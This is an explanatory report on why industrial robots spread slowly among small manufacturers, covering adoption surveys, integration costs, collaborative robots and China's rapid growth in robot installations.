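In 2019 the US Census Bureau surveyed more than 300,000 firms across the economy about the technology they used, and 69% responded. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that 2% of American firms had used robots between 2016 and 2018. In manufacturing the share was 8.7%, and those firms employed 45% of manufacturing workers. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) cautions that employment figures like this are an upper limit on the share of workers whom automation affects, since many people at a firm with robots do other work.

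The bureau also surveys about 50,000 individual plants each year. In 2018, 9.8% of them had robots, and these plants employed 22.5% of the workers (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023, *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*). This is half the share of workers found in the survey of firms, probably because many large firms own several plants. If a company has ten plants with 500 workers each and robots in only one, the survey of firms counts all 5,000 workers toward the share, while the survey of plants counts only the 500 at the plant with robots.

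The wording of the questions also affects how many manufacturers report having robots. Among single-plant manufacturers that answered both the plant survey and an earlier round of the firm survey, about 20% reported robots in the firm survey but only 14% in the plant survey, which defined robots in more detail.

*Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) uses a survey of nearly 16,000 German plants of all kinds. Only 8.2% of manufacturing plants had robots in 2018, but those plants employed about 30% of manufacturing workers. IFR's *Who is Using Robots in Germany?* calls the low share of plants with robots probably the most unexpected finding, because Germany is one of the world's five largest robot markets. Even among makers of vehicles and plastics, about three quarters of plants had no robot.

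The share was much higher in Denmark. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) combined customs records with a national survey and found that 31% of manufacturing firms had adopted robots by 2018. These firms accounted for about half of manufacturing sales.

| Manufacturers surveyed | Share with robots | Share of manufacturing workers they employ |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, 2016–2018 | 8.7% | 45% |
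| US plants, 2018 | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| US plants, 2019 | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| German plants, 2018 | 8.2% | about 30% |
| Danish firms, 2018 | 31% | about half of sales |

Part of the difference between countries probably comes from how many very small firms each survey includes. The American plant survey, for example, leaves out about 187,000 of the smallest plants, nearly two thirds of the total. If 3% of those had robots, the share for all American plants in 2018 would be about 5%. All these figures are several years old, and the world's robot stock has nearly doubled since 2019, so the shares are probably higher now.

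A few users own most of the robots. In German manufacturing, the median plant with robots had two, while the top tenth averaged 40. Across the German economy, 5% of the plants with robots owned 52% of the robots.

### Large plants and small ones

Large American plants are much more likely to have robots than small ones. The ranges in the next table cover plants of different ages, but age made little difference.

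| Employees at the plant | Share of US plants with robots, 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1–19 | 2–4% |
| 20–99 | 8–9% |
| 100–249 | 19–20% |
| 250 or more | 26–29% |

More than 70% of the largest plants had no robots either, so size alone was not enough to make a plant adopt them. Large plants have more robots partly because they have more production lines, and so more places where a robot might be useful. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that robots per worker also rise with plant size. If the number of production lines were the only reason, robots per worker would be the same in large and small plants.

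Danish firms that adopted robots were already larger than their competitors before they did so. Humlum found that the typical adopter had about 58 employees in the year before adoption, compared with 11 at other firms in the same industry. Growth brought about by the robots therefore doesn't explain this gap.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found that in Spain, too, firms that later bought robots already produced more, in total and per worker, than firms that did not. The study covers about 5,500 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, with around 1,900 surveyed each year. Exporters were also more likely to adopt robots, perhaps because they can spread the cost over more customers.

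Adoption then widened the gap. Koch and colleagues estimate that robots raised a firm's output by 20% to 25% within four years and its employment by about 10%. Firms without robots lost work to those that had them. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to half, the other firms lose about 10% of their jobs, according to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, a summary of the research. Some of the apparent benefit may reflect how adopters were already doing, since they are typically more productive and often on a different trend from other firms, as Acemoglu (2025) notes in work on Dutch data. Koch and colleagues adjust for differences they can measure, but a firm may buy robots because it expects a large order, which surveys don't record.

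### One long run or many short batches

A manufacturer has to pay for system integration before a robot makes anything, and much of that work is specific to one part. The following example uses invented but plausible figures.

A robot cell, including its controls and safety guarding, costs $80,000, and the owner can reuse it for any part. Each new part requires another $20,000 of fixtures, programming and trials. While the cell is running, it saves $25 an hour in wages, after maintenance and power costs. One shift is 2,000 hours a year.

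A large manufacturer uses the cell for a single part on two shifts. The cell costs the firm $100,000 and saves it $100,000 a year, so it pays for itself in one year.

A small manufacturer works one shift and makes five different parts in 40 batches a year. It needs five sets of fixtures and programs, which brings the initial cost to $180,000. Each change from one part to the next stops the cell for five hours and occupies a technician who costs $50 an hour. The cell runs for 1,800 hours a year and saves $45,000, but the technician's time costs $10,000. At a net saving of $35,000 a year, the payback time is just over five years.

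| Use of the cell | Initial cost | Net saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part, two shifts | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 year |
| One part, one shift | $100,000 | $50,000 | 2 years |
| Five parts in batches, one shift | $180,000 | $35,000 | 5.1 years |
| The same, with one part replaced each year | $180,000 | $15,000 | 12 years |
| The same, with two parts replaced each year | $180,000 | −$5,000 | Never |

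The last two rows show what happens when customers change their orders. If they replace two of the five parts each year, the small manufacturer spends $40,000 a year on new fixtures and programs, more than the robot saves. A worker could learn the new parts at little cost.

This manufacturer's cell would lose $5,000 a year even if the robot were free. But if the engineering for each part cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the cell would pay for itself in under three years, even with two new parts a year. The cost of engineering may be one reason the price cuts of the 1990s did not bring robots into more small factories. It also explains the appeal of collaborative robots, which their makers sell to small firms as easy to program.

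Integration costs vary a lot. The usual rule of thumb is that the robot makes up a third of the total cost, which puts integration at twice the price of the robot, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that puts it at up to four times the cost of the equipment. Humlum used the rule of thumb to estimate what Danish adopters paid. They spent an average of about $600,000 on robot machinery, so the full systems would have cost about $1.8 million, or 13% of an average adopter's annual sales.

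Humlum also estimated the cost using a model in which each firm compares the extra profit from robots with the cost of adopting them. He then worked out which costs would explain when firms adopted. For firms that adopted in 2015, this method gave a cost of about 25% of annual sales, nearly twice the estimated bill. The difference could be the cost of disrupting and reorganizing production, but it would also include any error in the model's estimate of the benefits.

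Danish adopters were 2.6 times as large as other firms in 2018. In the model, if every firm had faced the same adoption cost, only the largest would have adopted robots, and adopters would have been about six times as large as other firms. Firms of similar size must therefore face quite different costs or expect different benefits. A small firm that makes the same part for years may benefit more from a robot than a large one that makes custom machinery.

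### Other barriers, and how good the evidence is

Small manufacturers may also lack the staff, credit or steady orders needed to adopt robots. Most of the evidence for these barriers comes from surveys and correlations.

Acemoglu and colleagues report what American firms said had held them back. Firms could choose more than one reason.

| Reason | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
|---|---|---|
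| Not applicable to the business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Lacked skilled people | 1% | 4% |
| Lacked access to capital | 1% | 7% |
| Nothing held them back | 41% | 64% |

Firms with robots complained of cost and lack of capital much more often than firms without them. Their answers are more informative because they have had to pay for a robot and make it work. The answers from firms without robots are weak evidence that cost and credit hardly matter, because the survey covers the whole economy and most of these firms are not manufacturers. A law firm, for example, has no use for a welding robot at any price. A small machine shop might also answer "not applicable" because it makes 50 of each part and has never seen a robot that could do so profitably.

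The evidence on engineers and other skilled staff is mixed. German plants that had trouble finding skilled workers in 2014 were slightly less likely to adopt robots over the next four years, but the difference could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues suggest that plants need skilled workers to use robots, so a shortage of these workers can hold back adoption. A shortage of less skilled workers should have the opposite effect, because robots can take over some of their work.

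The best causal evidence concerns labour supply. In Denmark, Pozzoli and co-authors found that firms imported fewer robots when the share of migrants in their municipality rose. They used a shift-share method, which typically predicts migration to each area from where earlier migrants settled, so that local demand for workers does not distort the result. There is similar evidence from Germany, where manufacturing plants that had to raise wages when a minimum wage was introduced in 2015 were more likely to adopt robots, though Deng and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. These results help explain why firms want robots, but not why small firms have so few.

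Small manufacturers usually have no robot engineers, so they depend on integrators, the companies that design and install robot cells. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 250 American urban areas, about a fifth of which had an integrator. Areas with one were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be "robot hubs", where more plants use robots than expected for their industries. This may be because integrators make robots easier to buy, or because they open offices where they already have customers. The data cannot separate the two explanations. Integrators probably also find small jobs less attractive, because designing a single cell takes about as much work as designing the first of twenty identical ones.

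Single-shift working and uncertain orders have the least direct evidence, although working one shift instead of two doubles the payback time in the example. Exporting is a rough sign of larger or more dependable demand, and German exporters were 2.8 percentage points more likely to adopt robots than other plants of the same size. That difference is large, given that only about 3% of the plants without robots adopted them during the period. But exporters differ from other firms in many ways, including management and product quality.

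### Rental and subsidies

A rental company buys the robot and charges the manufacturer by the month or by the hour. This should help firms that are short of credit or unsure of their orders. Suppose the small manufacturer could rent the $80,000 of reusable equipment for $24,000 a year. Running one steady part on one shift, it would save $26,000 a year after rent and recover the $20,000 it spent on engineering in about nine months. If the customer left after a year, the manufacturer could return the robot and still be $6,000 ahead.

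Rental helps much less with batch work. With five parts that never change, the manufacturer would save only $11,000 a year after rent and would take nine years to recover the $100,000 of engineering. A rental company could pay for the engineering itself, but it would have to recover the money through higher fees and would risk the customer returning the robot before those fees had covered the cost of the fixtures.

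A subsidy has similar limits. A grant for 30% of the initial cost would shorten the payback time of a robot cell that always makes the same five parts from 5.1 years to 3.6. It would not help the manufacturer that replaces two parts a year, because that manufacturer's cell would lose money even if the grant covered the entire initial cost.

There is little firm evidence on whether subsidies or rental have changed how many small manufacturers use robots. China has subsidized robots on a large scale, but the American, German, Danish and Spanish studies do not measure the effect of either approach. The closest evidence is Humlum's simulation of a robot tax in Denmark, in which a temporary tax slowed adoption considerably because firms waited for it to end. A temporary subsidy would probably bring forward some purchases that firms would have made anyway, so a rise in sales during the programme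 would exaggerate its lasting effect.

### New users and repeat buyers

The stock of robots can grow because more firms start using them or because existing users buy more. Deng and colleagues could measure each separately because they asked German plants how many robots they had in each year from 2014 to 2018.

In manufacturing, the number of robots grew by 44% between 2014 and 2018. Plants that already had robots in 2014 contributed 31 percentage points of this growth, or about 70% of it, and new users contributed the other 13. The share of plants with robots rose even faster, from 5.2% to 8.2%, so more than a third of users in 2018 were new. These new users owned only about 9% of the robots, and had roughly a sixth as many per plant as established users.

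The split between new and existing users differed by industry. In vehicle making, where robots were already common, existing users bought most of the additional robots. In electrical equipment, the stock of robots grew by 312%, and new users accounted for 260 percentage points of that growth. Outside manufacturing, the stock grew by 132%, and new users accounted for 114 points.

About a quarter of the robots in the survey were outside manufacturing in 2018. When manufacturers and other businesses are combined, new users appear to account for about half of the growth across the German economy. However, the survey defines robots broadly, and 7% of farms and forestry businesses reported having them. Many of those are probably milking robots, which the IFR counts as service robots. The 70% share for existing users is therefore the better guide for industrial robots.

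About 70% of the Danish adopters that Humlum identified in customs records bought robots in only one year. A few large repeat buyers could still account for much of the growth, because this figure counts a firm with one robot the same as a firm with a hundred. Customs records also miss later purchases from Danish dealers.

The share of growth that comes from new users also depends on the length of the period. A German plant that bought its first robot in 2015 and ten more in 2020 would count as a new user between 2014 and 2018 but as an existing user after that. Nearly all growth over several decades comes from plants that once had no robots, while most growth over four or five years comes from plants that already knew how to use them.

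## Collaborative robots and the limits of easier programming

Many small manufacturers have nobody who can program a robot and little room for a fence around one. Collaborative robots are designed to be easy to program and safe to stand beside. If programming and space were the main obstacles, these robots should have spread quickly among firms that had never owned one. Universal Robots, a Danish start-up, sold its first collaborative arm in December 2008 to Linatex, a Danish supplier of industrial plastics and rubber.

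### How the arms work

A collaborative robot stops when it bumps into something. Its controller calculates how much torque each motor should need for the planned movement. If a motor needs noticeably more, the arm has probably hit an obstacle, and the controller stops it. Some makers also put torque sensors in the joints to detect lighter contact.

A person teaches the robot by hand guiding, pushing the arm to each position and pressing a button to store it, while the motors carry the arm's weight. The person then builds the program on a tablet from ready-made steps, such as moving to a position, closing the gripper or waiting for a machine to finish. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* recommends these arms to companies that have no engineers or that make small batches.

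This was a smaller change than it sounds, because welders were already teaching robots by storing positions in the early 1980s, though they steered the arm with buttons. Hand guiding is quicker, and users don't have to learn a programming language with the tablet, but each part still has to be in the right place.

### How contact limits slow the robot down

A 2016 ISO specification, TS 15066, sets limits on how hard a robot may hit or squeeze each part of the body. It also gives a formula for the highest safe speed, which treats the body part as a spring:

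v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part and m_H its mass. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries.

An arm with 20 kg of moving parts that carries 5 kg has an m_R of 15 kg. For a brief blow to the chest, the specification allows 280 newtons and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg, so the arm may move at up to 0.54 metres per second. A hand trapped against a table is stiffer, at 75,000 newtons per metre, and cannot recoil, so μ is the full 15 kg. With the same limit on the initial force, the maximum speed drops to 0.26 metres per second.

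Suppose the robot moves each part 0.8 metres and returns for the next, accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, and spends two seconds per cycle gripping and releasing.

| Situation | Top speed | Cycle time | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a fence | 2 m/s | 3.6 s | 1,000 |
| Could hit someone's chest | 0.54 m/s | 5.2 s | 690 |
| Could trap someone's hand | 0.26 m/s | 8.2 s | 440 |

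Heavier robots have to move even more slowly. An arm with 100 kg of moving parts and a 50 kg load could move at only 0.10 metres per second towards a hand it might trap. This is why most collaborative robots are small, and why the IFR considers them unsuitable for work that needs high speeds or heavy loads.

The lost speed matters little if the robot spends most of its time waiting. When it loads a machine tool that takes three minutes to cut each part, an extra five seconds hardly affects output. Where speed matters, a factory can use an ordinary robot with laser scanners that stop it when someone comes near.

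### Sales since the first count

The IFR first counted collaborative robots in 2019, when it published figures for the previous two years. Robotics & Automation News' *IFR report* gives about 11,100 collaborative robots for 2017. The table's figures for later years come from later IFR releases and, for 2020, from Statista's *Collaborative robots' installations worldwide between 2017 and 2020*. The 2024 figure is the 2023 count plus the 12% growth reported in IFR's *Press conference on World Robotics 2025* (2025).

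| Year | Collaborative robots installed | Share of all industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,100 | 3% |
| 2018 | under 14,000 | 3.2% |
| 2019 | about 18,000 | 4.8% |
| 2020 | 22,000 | about 6% |
| 2023 | 57,040 | 10.5% |
| 2024 | about 64,000 | about 12% |

The early figures are uncertain. IFR's *Robot investment reaches record 16.5 billion USD* put the 2018 total at under 14,000, an increase of 23%, but Statista later reported growth of roughly 70% for that year, which implies about 19,000. Statista's growth rate for 2020 likewise implies nearly 21,000 in 2019, not 18,000. The IFR probably revised its counts as more suppliers reported or reclassified their robots.

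From 2017 to 2024, annual installations of collaborative robots grew about 28% a year, while those of all industrial robots grew 4–5% a year. Collaborative robots accounted for more than a third of the increase in total annual installations over that period. Their growth slowed from an average of 37% a year between 2020 and 2023 to 12% in 2024. The IFR's September 2026 release on the 2025 market gives no separate figure for them.

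In May 2024, the research firm Interact Analysis predicted that collaborative robot shipments would rise by 22% that year, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Global cobot market exceeds $1bn in 2023, with strong growth forecast 2024-28* (2024). They rose by 13.8%, the firm later reported in *Global Collaborative Robot Shipment Growth Drops to New 13.8% Low in 2024*. It more recently forecast growth of 17.3% a year from 2025 to 2030 (Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*).

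Unit counts also overstate collaborative robots' share of spending. In North America, these robots made up 19.6% of the units that companies ordered in 2025 but only 10.7% of the value, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026). Collaborative robots cost about $33,000 each on average, compared with about $68,000 for other robots.

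### Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics

Universal Robots had sold 10,000 arms by about 2016, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Collaborative robots are driving the global market, says Universal Robots*. It sold them much faster than Kawasaki, which took nine years to sell its first 500 robots in the 1970s. Teradyne, an American maker of electronic test equipment, bought Universal Robots in 2015 for $285 million. In a Drives & Controls ranking that appears to date from 2023, Universal Robots was still the market leader, followed by Aubo and Jaka of China and Techman of Taiwan.

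Rethink Robotics, an American company, bet even more heavily on ease of use. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, started it in 2008. Its first robot, Baxter, had two arms and a screen that displayed a face, and went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000. A worker could teach it a task by moving its arms, without writing code. Springs in its joints softened collisions but made it imprecise. Its successor, Sawyer, had one arm and was more accurate.

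Rethink closed in October 2018. Sales had been weaker than it expected, it was running out of cash, and a prospective buyer had pulled out. The German automation company Hahn Group then bought Rethink's patents and software.

A lack of overall demand for collaborative robots cannot explain Rethink's closure, because worldwide installations rose by at least 23% that year. Baxter's imprecision is a more likely reason, since a robot that anyone can teach is of little use if it cannot reliably put a part into a machine's clamp. However, Rethink is only one case, and a company with more cash might have lasted long enough for Sawyer to succeed.

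### The costs that remained

A buyer still needs a gripper that fits the part and a way to present parts to the robot. If the robot picks from trays, someone has to fill them. The buyer also has to understand the process being automated. A worker can teach a welding robot the path along a seam by guiding its arm by hand, but someone must still choose the current, the wire speed and the angle of the torch so that the weld holds and the metal does not warp.

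The safety assessment has to cover the whole application. An arm that meets the force limit with a smooth plastic box may be dangerous with a sheet of metal, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a small patch of skin. When the part or gripper changes, the owner has to repeat the assessment. The IFR says collaborative robots usually need no additional safety measures, but before its first count it reported that customers were confused about when to use them and how to ensure safety.

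The earlier example of a small manufacturer shows how much these costs matter. The manufacturer replaces two of its five parts each year, and its cell costs $80,000 plus $20,000 per part for fixtures, programming and trials. The table assumes that programming makes up $5,000 of the $20,000 and the fence $10,000 of the $80,000. Each row includes the savings from the rows above it and ignores the robot's lower speed.

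| Improvement | Initial cost | Net saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | −$5,000 | Never |
| Programming costs nothing | $155,000 | $5,000 | 31 years |
| No fence | $145,000 | $5,000 | 29 years |
| Changing parts takes two hours instead of five | $145,000 | $14,000 | 10 years |
| Fixtures and trials cost $2,000 per part instead of $15,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | 2 years |

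The result depends on how much of the engineering cost is programming. If programming were $15,000 of the $20,000, free programming alone would cut the payback time to about four years. Simple jobs, such as moving boxes of various sizes onto a pallet with the same suction gripper, may be closer to this case. Müller suggests that hand guiding and libraries of ready-made programs can make an integrator unnecessary for simple tasks without a complex setup.

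Müller wrote in 2025 that for other work, the integrator is still "quite often the bottleneck". He added that the engineering of vision systems and processes often prevents companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, from adopting robots. This is fairly strong evidence that programming is not the only obstacle, because it comes from the robot makers' own association 17 years after Universal Robots' first sale. Buyers seem to agree, since Interact Analysis found them looking for complete solutions instead of separate equipment, according to Robotics 24/7's *Global cobot market exceeds $1 billion in 2023, more growth expected*.

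### Who uses them, and whether people work beside them

The IFR classifies a robot as collaborative by its design, regardless of how a factory uses it, so its sales figures include arms that work behind fences or alone at night. The federation says many collaborative robots do jobs that require no direct interaction with people, but does not say how many. A robot that works without a fence saves floor space, but it may just load a machine while workers walk past, without sharing a task with them.

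There is no good count of how many collaborative robots went to small firms either. The International Federation of Robotics gives the example of Shun Fu Enterprise, a two-person family welding business that uses a Universal Robots arm to keep up with orders. Ghirardello (2025), in *Collaboration as the Key to Navigating Transformation*, calls collaborative robots a more accessible entry point for small and medium-sized companies, though he says training workers remains essential. He runs the European business of Fanuc, which sells these robots, so his account is weak evidence of how many such companies have bought one.

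The available evidence suggests that collaborative robots go mainly to larger companies. Interact Analysis names the car industry as the biggest user worldwide and electronics as the biggest in China, and these two industries are also the largest buyers of ordinary robots. In 2024 it expected the major makers to concentrate on large customers. Small firms may still buy many collaborative robots, since some buyers in the car industry are small parts suppliers. The American, German and Danish adoption surveys cannot settle the question, because they end in 2018 or 2019, when collaborative robots were only about 5% of installations.

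### Programming by description or demonstration

Robot makers are now using AI to make programming easier still. A user might describe a task in ordinary words and have software write the program, or demonstrate the task several times and have software learn movements that adapt to small differences.

By late 2026 there were products and demonstrations but little public evidence of results in factories. FANUC America announced demonstrations of generative AI and of robots that adjust their movements in real time for a Chicago trade fair in June. In October ABB released software that lets people program its ordinary industrial robots from their own tablets or computers, and in November it introduced AI Robot Trainer for its EyeMotion vision platform (*Latest Industrial Robots News* (Odhiambo and Peterson, 2026)). The October software means that easy programming is no longer limited to collaborative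 robots.

Statements by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) differ in emphasis. *What's Next in Automation* (2026), a presentation from June, listed robots that non-experts can deploy and operate under the heading "Future". In September the IFR said that easier programming and integration were already reducing deployment costs, but it gave no figures. It would help to know how many hours it takes to get from delivery to steady production, with and without the new tools, and how often an engineer has to step in.

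### Was software the constraint?

Sales of collaborative robots give a rough upper limit on how much the first wave of easier programming and fenceless operation increased robot installations. In 2024, factories installed about 64,000 collaborative robots and 478,000 other industrial robots. Even if none of the buyers of collaborative robots would otherwise have bought a robot, these machines raised that year's installations by only 13%. The effect of these features was probably smaller, because some buyers would otherwise have chosen a small ordinary arm, and low prices must have attracted others who did not care about programming.

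However, this limit leaves out any ordinary robots that factories bought because those had also become easier to program. Collaborative robots are also slower and weaker than ordinary ones, so their sales understate the demand for a fast, strong robot that is equally easy to use. The rapid growth in their sales suggests that the difficulty of programming and the need for fences deterred some buyers. But the sales are hard to reconcile with the idea that these obstacles were the main reason most factories had no robot.

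The case provides much less evidence about software that can perceive parts and adapt to them. Such software could reduce the need for fixtures, feeders and trials, which made the largest difference to the small manufacturer's payback time. A standard collaborative robot leaves most of those costs in place.

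## China's rise from a few thousand robots to more than two million

China had 7,096 industrial robots at the end of 2004, slightly fewer than Sweden. UNECE's forecasts the following year included separate figures for Japan, Germany, Italy, France and Britain but not for China. By the end of 2024 China had 2,027,000 robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The number grew by an average of 33% a year over those 20 years, equivalent to doubling every two and a half years.

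Most of the early figures in the next table come from *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019), an economic study that draws on the federation's sales data. The Chinese figure for 2022 is approximate and comes from the consultancy Sinolytics.

| Year | Robots installed in China | Share of world | Robots installed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 380 | 0.4% | 98,300 |
| 2004 | 3,493 | 3.7% | 91,900 |
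| 2010 | 15,000 | 12% | 105,600 |
| 2013 | 36,600 | 21% | 141,500 |
| 2016 | 87,000 | 30% | 207,300 |
| 2022 | 290,000 | 52% | 263,000 |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 54% | 247,000 |
| 2025 | 354,000 | 59% | 249,000 |

China became the largest national market in 2013 and overtook Japan in operational stock in 2016, when it had about 340,000 robots. Its stock grew by 38% a year from 2004 to 2016, but growth slowed to 25% a year from 2016 to 2024. Adding the 354,000 robots installed in 2025 and subtracting the 36,600 that left the count under the 12-year rule brings the stock to about 2.34 million, 16% more than in 2024.

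### The world without China

Annual robot installations grew by 9.2% a year worldwide from 2004 to 2025, but by only 4.9% outside China. China accounted for more than two thirds of the worldwide increase in annual installations over that period.

Installations outside China rose by 7% a year until 2016 but by only 2% a year after that, and they are now below their 2022 level. Japan's flat market lowers the average. In countries other than China and Japan, installations grew by 6.7% a year from 2004 to 2025.

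The stock outside China grew by 5.9% a year from 2004 to 2024, fast enough to double every 12 years. The true rate was a little higher, because Japan's 2004 stock still included simpler machines.

A reasonable base rate for robot growth in established industrial economies is therefore about 5% or 6%, well below the 8.8% growth rate of the world stock. Even this lower rate depends partly on China, because when a factory moves there, its robot purchases count toward China's total instead.

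### Wages and the supply of workers

Chinese manufacturing wages almost tripled after inflation between 2005 and 2016, rising by 9.7% a year, according to Cheng and colleagues. By 2015 an hour of factory labour cost about $3.30, more than in India, Thailand or Vietnam.

At a wage of $3.30 an hour, a $60,000 robot cell that replaces one worker on each of two shifts would save $13,200 a year and pay for itself in four and a half years. Ten years earlier, the wage was about $1.30, assuming the same growth rate, and the cell would have taken more than 11 years to pay for itself.

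Minimum wage increases provide evidence that higher wages caused firms to buy robots. In *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) used customs records to identify firms that imported robots. They compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, which tend to have similar economies but can have different minimum wages. From 2004 to 2007, the minimum wage made almost no difference to robot adoption. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% increase raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, or about one extra firm in 900. The change between the two periods fits the payback example, because when labour is very cheap, a 10% rise in its cost still leaves a robot unprofitable.

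*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that minimum wages increased robot imports between 2001 and 2012. An earlier version, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, found a larger effect in big firms and in labour-intensive industries. It also estimated that one robot replaced about 15 workers, which seems too high for a typical purchase. Fifteen workers at $3.30 an hour cost about $99,000 a year, so the $60,000 cell would pay for itself in seven months and almost every factory would want one. The first importers probably had unusually good uses for robots, and they may have installed other machinery at the same time.

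Higher wages have encouraged robot adoption in the United States too. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared American factories near state borders and found that a 10% higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. If Chinese firms responded to average wages in the same proportion, the near-tripling of wages would have slightly more than doubled adoption. China's stock of robots grew about 35-fold in those years. The comparison is rough because it applies an American estimate to a much larger wage change and compares the number of adopters with the number of robots. Still, the gap is so wide that wages can explain only part of the boom.

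A shrinking workforce explains less of the early growth than people often suppose. China's working-age population began to fall only in 2015, two years after the country became the largest robot market. Cheng and colleagues put manufacturing employment at 62 million in 2005 and 103 million in 2016, so factories were hiring while they bought robots. But the supply of new workers was growing more slowly, which probably raised wages and led more workers to resign.

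In a survey of 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong, on the coast, and Hubei, in the interior, Cheng and colleagues found that robots were more common at firms with more resignations and at firms with higher wages. On average, 31% of a firm's workers left voluntarily each year. Among firms of similar size and capital per worker in the same industry and province, those with resignation rates one standard deviation above average (higher than at about five sixths of firms) were 2.7 percentage points more likely to use robots. Firms with wages one standard deviation above average were 3.1 points more likely to use them. Both differences are large, since only 8.6% of the firms had robots in 2015, but they are correlations from a single year.

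### New factories, electronics and electric cars

Robots are a better investment in a new factory than in an old one. Suppose a manual production line costs $40,000, and one with robots costs $100,000 but saves $20,000 a year. A company building a new plant has to buy one or the other, so the robots cost an extra $60,000, which it recovers in three years. A company with a working manual line has to spend the full $100,000, plus perhaps $20,000 in lost production during the changeover, and needs six years to recover it.

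China was building many factories. It has made more cars than any other country since 2008, and more than the United States and Japan combined since 2009. According to Cheng and colleagues, it also makes over 70% of the world's computers and electronics. The car and electronics industries use the most robots everywhere, and around 2016 they had 69% of the robots in Chinese manufacturing, close to their share worldwide.

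The robot counts do not distinguish new factories from old ones, so nobody can say how much of China's boom came from new construction. A recent case from Brazil supports the idea that new construction matters. Carmakers there installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks the most likely reason was investment by Chinese carmakers. The new plants came with robots even though Brazil's wages and policies differ from China's.

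Robots also spread to more kinds of work in China. In 2005 the four most common applications, which included plastic moulding and arc welding, made up 75% of the market. By 2015 the top four made up 54%, and Chinese factories used robots for about as wide a range of jobs as factories elsewhere.

The electronics industry has been China's largest buyer of robots since 2016. Its installations grew by 16% a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with 13% for carmakers. Xinhua reported that growth in 2025 was much faster in the car industry and in metal and machinery.

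| Industry in China | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | +16% |
| Cars and car parts | 57,200 | 78,900 | +38% |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | +44% |
| All others, including unknown | 100,200 | 100,000 | 0% |

The three largest industries accounted for all of the growth in 2025. The others together bought about as many robots as the year before, although the paper industry bought 15% more.

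China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) links the carmakers' record robot purchases to investment in electric vehicles. Robots used to make batteries are harder to trace because the published totals do not list them separately. Standard industrial classifications group batteries with electrical equipment, so some of the robots used to make electric cars and their batteries may be counted under electronics. Lithium-ion battery output is still growing quickly and was 57% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, according to 环球网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026).

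China also dominates some very small markets. Its textile, leather and clothing factories installed 5,700 robots in 2024, 95% of the world total for those industries. The small worldwide total is a sign of how little robots have done so far with soft materials.

### What state policy contributed

In 2013 China's industry ministry issued guidance calling for 100 robots per 10,000 workers. Two years later the government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country into more advanced manufacturing. The plan's targets for 2020 were 150 robots per 10,000 workers and domestic production of 100,000 robots a year. Provinces and cities offered subsidies of their own.

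Installations in China rose by 59% in 2013 and 56% in 2014, before Made in China 2025 existed, and then by 20% in 2015 and 27% in 2016. The federation's president, Jane Heffner, says China's success is "based on its national robotics strategy", which she dates to ten years ago, but this does not fit the timing of the growth very well. The ministry's guidance and the first city programmes may have contributed to the 2014 increase, but China was already the largest market by then.

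Cheng and colleagues asked firms about subsidies and found that 15% of those using robots in 2015 had received one for buying them. Even if none of these firms would have bought a robot without the money, the subsidies would have raised the share of firms with robots only from 7.3% to 8.6%. The true effect could have been larger if the subsidized firms bought unusually many robots, or if subsidies to robot makers lowered prices for everyone. The survey also came early, when many local programmes were new.

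Political connections may also have mattered. State-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to have robots. But after adjusting for the other factors measured, firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use them. Party membership had no clear association with spending on other machinery, so some managers may have bought robots because officials favoured the technology.

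Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, began paying firms to replace workers with robots in 2014. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied, with investments of over 10 billion yuan that eliminated 71,000 jobs, according to a People's Daily report quoted by Cheng and colleagues. The investment comes to about $21,000 per job eliminated. A worker paid $3.30 an hour for 2,500 hours a year costs $8,250, so the average investment would pay for itself in about two and a half years. If the city's figures are right, many of these firms had good reason to invest without a subsidy, and the public money they received bought little additional automation.

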